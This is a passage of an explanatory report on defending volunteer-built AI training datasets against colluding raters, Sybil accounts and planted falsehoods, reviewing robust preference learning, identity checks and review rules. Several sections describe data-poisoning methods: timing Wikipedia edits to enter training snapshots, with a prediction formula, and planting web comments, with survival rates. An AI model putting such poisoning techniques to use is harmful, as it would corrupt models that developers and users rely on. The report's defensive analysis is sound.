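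*A Data Prism* (Meister and Valiant, 2017) describes a method that needs far fewer ratings from each person. If reliable raters make no mistakes and everyone judges *r* random items, the organisers need a share of reliable raters above 1 ÷ 2^*r* and a fixed number of trusted ratings. With two ratings per person, just over a quarter of the raters must be reliable, and with ten, just over one in 1,024. However, the number of raters required grows roughly as the number of items to the power *r*. Even with two ratings each, a dataset the size of OpenAssistant's would need about 26 billion people.

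Neither theorem helps much with small languages. Many of OpenAssistant's languages had only about 900 messages, and one fluent speaker the organisers trusted could have read them all in 30 hours.

### Preference learning that allows for unreliable raters

Developers can also deal with unreliable raters later, when they train a model on the preference data. Huang and colleagues adapted the Dawid–Skene method to estimate each annotator's reliability and the most likely preference for each pair of answers. Their system drops pairs that look like ties and gives less weight in training to pairs on which reliable annotators disagree.

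The reliability weighting raised the share of pairs classed as ties from 12% under equal voting to 29%, across 10,461 comparisons from the 227 annotators. It also raised the win rate of a version of Llama 3, trained with one common method, from 43.7% to 46.6% against an older GPT-4 model on a set of difficult requests. Most of the other results also improved, though a few fell slightly.

These experiments used ordinary disagreement between annotators rather than planted colluders. Like Dawid and Skene's model, the method assumes that annotators make errors independently, so a group that always agreed could be given more weight. It may also be unfair to newcomers, since Huang and colleagues found that most annotators with very low scores had labelled too few pairs for a stable estimate.

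Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, estimate how attentive chatbot users are when they choose between two answers. The chatbot shows one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model, and attentive users should prefer the stronger model more often. The chance that a user does so is

½ + η(μ − ½),

where μ is the stronger model's usual success rate and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If μ is 70%, a fully attentive user chooses the stronger model 70% of the time and a careless one 50%. After 34 choices, these are about 24 and 17 on average. A cut-off between them would still misjudge about one user in nine of either kind.

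Cai and Li's model describes users who choose at random, not users who lie. Someone who always chose the weaker model would probably look careless and lose their influence. A partisan who lied about only one subject would look attentive, and the developer would keep their dishonest choices along with the honest ones.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) addresses deliberate attacks. Its method calculates how much damage each pair could do if someone had flipped it, which depends on how different the two answers are, as measured by the model. It doesn't try to identify dishonest raters or flipped pairs. The developer assumes that at most *K* pairs were flipped and removes the *K* pairs that could do the most damage. A gentler version keeps those pairs but gives them less weight.

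An attacker can't evade the calculation by flipping a pair, because the difference between the answers stays the same. Yang and colleagues also prove a limit on how far any set of up to *K* flips can move the trained model, whether or not the raters collude. They tested the method against deliberate flipping on three preference datasets, mostly with simplified models. Removal helped most when the attacker had flipped the pairs that could do the most damage.

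Even when nobody attacks, the method discards pairs with very different answers, and these may be the most useful pairs for training. It may also miss small but important falsehoods. The model would probably treat two answers as very similar if they differed only in whether they gave a chlorine limit of 4 or 40 milligrams per litre, so the flipped pair would stay in the training data.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied raters who misreport their preferences to get a model they like better. They proved that, in the worst case, one such rater can make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad by reporting a strong preference about something that none of the raters, including that one, cares about.

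Their remedy estimates what each rater values and takes the median, while allowing for uncertainty in the estimates. Suppose five raters value politeness at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If the last one reports 100 instead, the mean rises from 3 to 22, but the median stays at 3. This removes most of the incentive for one person to lie, but the guarantee doesn't cover a group. If the first two raters both reported 100 and the others reported honestly, the median would rise to 5.

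Kleine Buening and colleagues support the method with proofs rather than an experiment on colluders. The method also needs enough ratings from each person to estimate what that person values, and 34 may not be enough. It relies on special assumptions about the choices available to the model. Without them, any method that removes every incentive to lie can, in the worst case, give *k* raters only 1/*k* of the average benefit they could have had.

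OpenAssistant's voting rule, ranked pairs, was already harder to manipulate than some alternatives. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) recommends rules that, like ranked pairs, always choose an answer if it beats every other answer one to one. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) adds that standard preference training approaches a rule that rewards honesty when raters can misreport which answer they prefer but not how strongly they prefer it. But honest voting would be the best choice only for raters with ordinary preferences about the model, so the rule would not stop a saboteur who wanted a bad result.

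| Method | Problem it addresses | Test against colluders |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Annotators with different reliability | None reported in the main experiments, which used real disagreement |
| Cai and Li | Users who choose at random | None in the model, which has no colluders |
| Yang and colleagues | A limited number of deliberate flips | Yes, in the sense of planned flips by one attacker |
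| Kleine Buening and colleagues | One person who misreports for personal benefit | None, and the proof doesn't cover groups |

### Screening the text itself

Organisers can also check the text volunteers write, regardless of who voted for it. Toxicity classifiers such as Detoxify miss politely worded falsehoods. A language model can catch some of them by comparing each answer with what it has learned about the subject, as Cleanlab's software did for the Dolly dataset.

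False alarms are a problem because planted answers are so rare. Suppose that 50 of the roughly 60,000 answers in OpenAssistant's finished conversations were planted falsehoods. A language model that caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the honest answers would flag 40 false answers and about 3,000 honest ones. The organisers would need about 100 hours to read them all at two minutes each, and if they deleted them unread, they would lose about 75 honest answers for each planted one. These error rates are invented, but even a much more accurate model would flag mostly honest answers.

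A group can also run a public screening tool on its own messages and rewrite them until they pass. Even a screen designed to find harmful training data may miss some of it. Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that data could pass such a screen and still make a model misaligned.

Screening with a language model can also undermine the dataset's purpose. If the model rejects every answer that conflicts with its own, the dataset gradually comes to reflect that model's knowledge and opinions. OpenAssistant and Aya collected human writing partly because it could contain things that existing models got wrong. A model might mistake a poem in a traditional Telugu form for an error if its training data included few such poems.

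### Dissent that looks like an attack

A serious objection to all these checks is that they may silence honest minorities. Suppose 100 people rate 100 answers. Seventy answers are factual, and everyone agrees about them. The other 30 concern religion, and on those 20 raters consistently disagree with the remaining 80. The Dawid–Skene method would estimate the minority's reliability at about 70% and give their ratings less weight, even on the factual answers, which they judged as well as everyone else.

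A coordinated group that judged the factual answers honestly and lied about the 30 religious ones would produce exactly the same votes. No calculation that uses only the votes can distinguish the two explanations, and collecting more votes won't help because each new one fits both equally well.

Trusted ratings don't remove the difficulty, because the same mathematics can remove saboteurs or extract one group's opinions, depending on who supplies those ratings. In the model that Steinhardt and colleagues use, a reliable rater is someone who tends to agree with the organisers. If the organisers belong to the majority, their ratings will select the majority's group. Meister and Valiant present this kind of selection as a useful feature of their own method. A market researcher could hire a few students to rate some products, then use their ratings to recover the preferences of all the students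 in a much larger survey.

Whether a disagreement counts as an error also depends on what the organisers want from their raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles. Raters may apply the designers' preferences, provide evidence about some independent standard, or have the authority to decide how the model should behave. A rater who accepts the wrong chlorine limit has provided bad evidence, but one who dislikes how an assistant discusses religion may be using authority that the project gave them. The paper criticises projects that mix these roles in their instructions, and suggests that this may partly explain why raters so often disagree.

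Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in how inconsistent raters were, which is some evidence that filtering for inconsistency doesn't just remove one kind of person. Removing the most inconsistent raters still raised the average harm ratings, so a filter can change a model's values without targeting any particular group. The researchers consider it an open question whether such filtering improves reward models.

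The danger to minorities is smaller if organisers use reliability scores to decide whose work to read first, instead of automatically deleting the work of low-scoring raters. A reader who opened the 30 disputed answers would see that they were all about religion, and could ask the raters to explain their objections. Honest dissenters could usually do this, but a well-prepared malicious group could too. For factual questions, the reader could check the answers against outside sources. Scoring reliability separately for factual questions and questions of value would also prevent a rater's unpopular opinion about religion from reducing the weight given to their answers about chlorine.

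## Which rules for joining, reviewing and releasing would limit a coordinated group?

Identity checks would do most to stop one person from running many accounts, and assigning reviews at random would do most to stop a group from approving its own messages. A delay before release would leave time to undo last-minute tampering. No rule reliably stops several real people who share a plan and write plausible falsehoods. Most of these rules also shut out some honest contributors or need more staff than a volunteer project can afford.

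### Why free accounts can't rule out Sybils

Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that a network open to strangers can't rule out Sybil accounts, which are multiple accounts run by one participant, unless a trusted authority checks that each account belongs to a different participant. Douceur was writing about computers that store files or do calculations for one another, but the argument also fits volunteer projects. To check whether two accounts belong to different people, a project can ask an authority, test the accounts itself, or rely on accounts it has already accepted to vouch for them.

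A test for new accounts helps only if one person can't pass it twice. If a site asks each new account to solve a one-minute puzzle, someone can solve puzzles one after another for three hours and get 180 accounts. To prevent this, everyone would have to take the test at the same time, which is hardly practical for 13,500 volunteers who join over several months. Douceur proved that even then, a participant with ten times the resources of the weakest one can present ten identities.

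Recommendations from existing members have a similar weakness. If a project admits anyone whom three members recommend, three dishonest members can admit as many false accounts as they like. An outsider can also exploit the rule by presenting a different name to each group of three members, if members check newcomers at different times. With 500 honest members, that person could obtain up to 166 accounts.

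An authority avoids these problems only if it gives each person a single identity. Email providers and Discord don't guarantee this. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur gives no method for ensuring it, and that in practice someone has to check people manually or in person. The authority must also find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

| Rule for joining | What it makes harder | What still gets through | Whom it shuts out |
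|---|---|---|---|
| Open accounts | Very little | Sybil accounts | Almost nobody |
| Invitation by members | Attacks by strangers | False accounts that a few members recommend | People who know nobody in the project |
| Identity check | One person using many accounts | Several people with a shared plan, or borrowed identities | People who lack documents or won't show them |
| Employment, as at Databricks | Attacks by outsiders | Dishonest or careless employees | Everyone outside the company |
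| Paid panel | Opening many accounts, if the panel company checks identities | Pasted machine text and dishonest ratings | People in countries or languages the panel doesn't cover |

A volunteer project wouldn't have to inspect passports itself. *Personhood Credentials* (2025) describes a system in which people prove their identity once to an issuer, then use the resulting credential on many sites without showing the evidence again. Volunteers could then avoid sending documents to a small project with little experience of protecting them, but they would still have to trust the issuer.

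However, a single check gives no lasting guarantee. *Human Challenge Oracle* (2026) warns that people with many identities can keep them active cheaply using software or hired labour. It proposes repeated tasks that need a person's attention in real time, so that running 50 accounts takes about 50 times as much effort as running one. These tasks would have to stay hard for AI, and they would also interrupt honest volunteers.

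### Paid panels

Two large preference datasets recruited paid contributors instead of allowing open sign-up. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Meta hired annotators through a data-labelling platform for its Community Alignment dataset, as Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) report in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*.

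| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Contributors | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Hourly pay | £9 | $28 to $90, depending on education and country |
| Comparisons of answers | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median comparisons per person | 19 | 67 |
| People who judged the same request | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 requests |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |

Meta trained all its annotators and gave them attention tests. Annotators also explained their choices in 44% of comparisons, and people audited these explanations. These checks would expose someone who clicked at random, but a partisan could write a sensible explanation for a dishonest choice. At least ten people judged some of the requests, which gives developers a better check because they can compare one person's choice with those of at least nine others. Developers can't do this with PRISM, because no two people judged the same answers.

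Both projects also limited contributors to writing requests and judging answers, while language models wrote the answers. Someone who wanted to plant a false chlorine limit would have had to get a model to generate it. Hillel and colleagues found that an attacker restricted in this way had far less effect than one who could write false answers directly. This restriction may protect the data more than payment does, but it excludes the human-written answers that OpenAssistant, Dolly and Aya set out to collect.

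Paying people doesn't guarantee that they do the work themselves. Kirk and colleagues asked participants not to use language models and warned that they wouldn't pay those who did, but they had no software to prevent it. They later read 100 random texts and judged none of them to be machine-written. If they could always recognise machine text, finding none would suggest that less than about 3% of all the texts were machine-written. But machine text is hard to recognise, and a detection program gave a score of 88% to a text they firmly believed a person had written.

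Payment doesn't guarantee honest ratings either. Kirk and colleagues couldn't rule out that some people chose a "bad" model because an offensive one was more interesting to talk to. A group could also have joined together, since panel members choose their own studies. The researchers set up 33 separate national studies outside Britain and the United States to avoid relying on the busiest countries. This made the sample more varied, but a few friends could have made up a large share of a small national study.

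One volunteer wrote all of Aya's Zulu entries. Neither paid panel could have replaced that volunteer, because Prolific's participants had to be fluent in English and Community Alignment covered only five countries.

### Random assignment and extra reviews

Assigning messages to reviewers at random is the easiest reviewing rule to implement, and it prevents the simplest attack, in which three accounts approve one another's messages. For this to work, the project must count only reviews of assigned messages. It should also hide authors' names, which Aya displayed, and limit how many messages reviewers can skip so that they can't keep skipping until they get a friend's.

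Assigning messages at random mostly burdens specialists. A chemist who can't look for chemistry questions has to skip or guess at many others. The site could let reviewers choose a subject and assign messages at random within it, but then a coordinated group would only have to outnumber the few other reviewers who chose that subject.

A project could also require more agreement for messages from new accounts. The table compares OpenAssistant's probable rule with one that requires four acceptances out of five.

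| Message from a new account | Passes with two of three | Passes with four of five |
|---|---|---|
| Insult, when a group does 10% of reviews | 2.8% | 0.05% |
| Disguised falsehood that 80% of reviewers accept | 89.6% | 73.7% |
| Good answer that 95% of reviewers accept | 99.3% | 97.7% |

The stricter rule almost eliminates insults but still lets through nearly three-quarters of disguised falsehoods. It also rejects about three times as many good answers from newcomers. If OpenAssistant had applied it to everyone's first ten messages, its 13,500 volunteers would have had to complete up to 270,000 reviews on top of the roughly 461,000 they did. The actual number would have been lower because many people wrote fewer than ten messages.

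### Trust earned over time

To edit some protected Wikipedia pages, an account must be old enough and have made enough edits. A volunteer dataset could restrict reviewing similarly, for example by counting an account's reviews only after the project has accepted 20 of its messages.

At ten minutes per message, 20 messages take more than three hours. A group that wanted 51 busy accounts, enough to do about a tenth of OpenAssistant's reviews, would have needed 170 hours to prepare them. The rule would also make bans more effective, because the group would lose hours of work with each banned account instead of just an email address.

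But Douceur's objection to puzzles applies here too, because one patient person can build up trusted accounts one after another. A language model can now write 20 harmless answers in minutes. Once the accounts are trusted, that person can start using them to approve falsehoods.

Honest volunteers would find the rule harder to satisfy than a coordinated group would. OpenAssistant's volunteers wrote about 11 messages each on average, and a few people wrote a large share, so most would probably never have qualified as reviewers. With fewer honest reviewers, any group that qualified would have had a larger share of the votes. A project could reduce this problem if it let people qualify by accurately reviewing messages its organisers had already checked, which takes less time than writing.

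### How a cap could empty a small dataset

A cap on each person's share is meant to stop one contributor from dominating a language. Suppose six people write 460 prompt-and-answer pairs in a small language, and nobody may supply more than 20% of the pairs released.

| Contributor | Pairs written | Pairs released under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 30 |
| B | 60 | 30 |
| C | 40 | 30 |
| D | 30 | 30 |
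| E | 20 | 20 |
| F | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 460 | 150 |

The project has to discard two-thirds of the data. Cutting A's share reduces the total, which lowers the cap for everyone, so B and C then exceed it too. The cuts stop at 150 pairs, when the 20% cap is 30 pairs.

If D, E and F had never joined, the project could not release any data under a 20% cap, because the three remaining contributors could supply at most 60% of a dataset between them. A cap of share *c* requires at least 1 ÷ *c* contributors. A 20% cap would have removed every Aya language with fewer than five contributors, including Zulu and Sindhi.

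A dishonest contributor could get around the cap. If A opened three more accounts and divided the 300 pairs equally among the four, each account would hold 75, which is less than 20% of 460. The project would release everything, and A would have written 65% of it. Without an identity check, the cap would therefore remove an honest enthusiast's work but not a Sybil attacker's.

A fixed limit, such as 500 pairs per person, can't remove everything from a small dataset, but one person could still write all of it. For rare languages, publishing everything and stating each contributor's share is probably better, because developers can then decide how much to use.

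### Edits timed just before a snapshot

Wikipedia's editors usually remove vandalism within minutes, but developers train models on periodic copies of the site, called snapshots. A false edit that is present when an article is copied stays in that snapshot permanently. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) worked out how an attacker could time such an edit.

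The software copied English articles in a fixed order, over nearly a day, and at a fairly steady pace. An attacker could therefore predict when it would reach an article:

expected time = start of this snapshot + (time copied last time − start of last snapshot).

If the last snapshot reached the article on water chlorination nine hours after it began, the next one would probably take about nine hours too. Researchers could predict the time to within about an hour on average. Of the edits that editors reversed, about 32% stayed up longer than that.

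An attacker also has to avoid editing too late, because the software may already have copied the article. Allowing for both risks, Carlini and colleagues estimated that well-timed edits could have entered the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles. In the other languages they studied, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. They based these estimates on past edits and did not change any articles. Limits on editing and blocks on suspicious users would probably have kept a real attack well below these figures.

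Wikipedia could copy articles for its snapshot in random order over 24 hours. Given that vandalism takes an average of 2.5 hours to detect, this would protect about 90% of articles from a randomly timed malicious edit. Wikipedia could also wait before publishing the snapshot and apply corrections made in the meantime. Editors would have reversed 50% of vandalism after five minutes and 90% after a day. Only corrections from trusted moderators should count, because attackers could otherwise use the wait to delete good material.

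A coordinated group could also time its changes for the last day before a volunteer dataset is released. OpenAssistant was less exposed than Wikipedia to late additions, since messages normally needed three reviews, but more exposed to late deletions. Its second release is dated 5 November 2023, and the newest message in its finished conversations is from the previous afternoon, so any wait before export was short. If five accounts had red-flagged good prompts that evening, moderators would have had little time to restore them. Aya published original pairs regardless of ratings, so a falsehood submitted on the last day could be included without anyone's approval.

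A two-week freeze would help with both problems if the project had a trusted reader for each language. It wouldn't help with a false chlorine limit that reviewers had already read and believed.

### What has changed since 2023

Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, has been replacing the snapshot process that Carlini and colleagues studied. The new system exports articles from a stored table that is updated daily, according to *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, an entry in Wikimedia Phabricator, its public task tracker. The old method of predicting when the software would reach each article may therefore no longer work, although an edit made just before the daily update might still get into the snapshot.

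The new files come with checksums, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export*. These are short codes that let developers confirm that a download matches the published file. They would reveal tampering after publication, but not a false edit already in the article. Wikimedia's descriptions of the new exports don't mention random ordering or a wait for review. Developers can also get bulk copies from Wikimedia Enterprise on a schedule they choose, which an attacker would find harder to predict.

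Wikipedia is also only a small part of what models learn from. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, note that it supplies just 0.067% of the documents in one modern training collection. They studied comment sections instead, by simulating how comments would pass through the software that prepares web text for training. They found comments on 3.4% of pages. When they inserted their own, 71.9% survived the extraction of text, and 5.5% of those survived filtering. This gives

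0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%.

An attacker would have to post on about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training data, but software could do the posting. A group that wants to influence models may find this easier than getting past OpenAssistant's reviewers. But web text enters at the first stage of training, and later training can weaken its effect. In experiments by Graf and colleagues, a model with 709 million parameters kept less than 15% of a planted preference after instruction tuning. Volunteer conversations enter during instruction tuning itself, so they avoid this weakening.

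### Tracing a contributor without exposing them

Because OpenAssistant published author codes, a developer who found the false chlorine limit could delete everything from the same account with a simple filter. It published only counts and results for reviews. Publishing reviewer codes too, as FineWeb-C does for its annotators, would help expose accounts that approve each other's work. But in a language with five active people, most could probably guess who had rejected their work, and reviewers might become less willing to criticise a friend.

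Codes don't make people anonymous. One message about a difficult manager reveals little, but 300 messages from the same person may also mention a town, an illness and a religion. The risk is greater in PRISM, which links conversations about subjects such as abortion and workplace disputes to detailed profiles. Kirk and colleagues removed direct identifiers, searched for personal details and prohibited attempts to identify participants, but they acknowledge that the risk remains.

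The same codes let honest people withdraw. PRISM's participants had 14 days after submitting their data to withdraw it. Anyone in the published dataset can still ask for removal, and the researchers promise to do this within 30 days of confirming the person's identity. Neither kind of removal affects copies that others have already downloaded or models they have already trained.

A reasonable compromise is to publish author codes without personal profiles and share the full review record only with auditors who agree to confidentiality. The public would then have to trust the auditors, but volunteers' opinions of their colleagues would stay private. Rejected messages are also worth publishing, as they were in OpenAssistant, but the project should first remove any that contain personal details.

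### The cost of moderation

OpenAssistant's founder, Yannic Kilcher, announced the project's closure in a video on 24 October 2023. Willison's *OpenAssistant is Completed* reports that the organisers considered the project a success because other teams had used its data, but could no longer justify the burden of running the infrastructure and moderation teams. Stricter rules would have added to that burden.

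If OpenAssistant's 625,000 tasks took an average of two minutes each, volunteers gave about 21,000 hours. Paying them would have cost about £190,000 at PRISM's rate, or between $580,000 and $1.9 million at Meta's, before any fees or staff. Moderation can also harm the people who do it. Ziems and colleagues raise concerns about moderators' mental health because the work often involves prolonged exposure to disturbing material.

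### Volunteers, paid annotators and synthetic data in 2025 and 2026

Projects have divided the work between people and models differently. FineWeb-C still relied on volunteers in 2025, but only to label existing web pages. Community Alignment paid people to judge answers written by a model, while Olmo 3's developers used models to generate the reasoning behind answers. *PRISM-X* (2026) brought back 530 of PRISM's 1,500 participants and ran experiments with human and simulated users. These examples suggest that people now more often provide judgments and labels while models write more of the text, but there are too few examples to establish a trend.

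A coordinated group can't sign up to contribute synthetic data, which models generate, but such data lacks much of the variety that volunteers provide. Zhang and colleagues compared 21 models with people in five countries and found that the models' English answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model wrote four answers to the same request in the usual way, the set included one that reflected traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Asking for four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%. Developers can therefore recover some variety without open sign-up, but only among answers that a model can already write.

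Synthetic data can also inherit poison from the text it is based on. When Graf and colleagues had models rewrite poisoned web text, the rewriting removed the traces of unnatural attacks, such as those meant to make a model produce nonsense, but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims. A developer who had a model rewrite OpenAssistant's answers might therefore remove an odd trigger phrase but keep the wrong chlorine limit.
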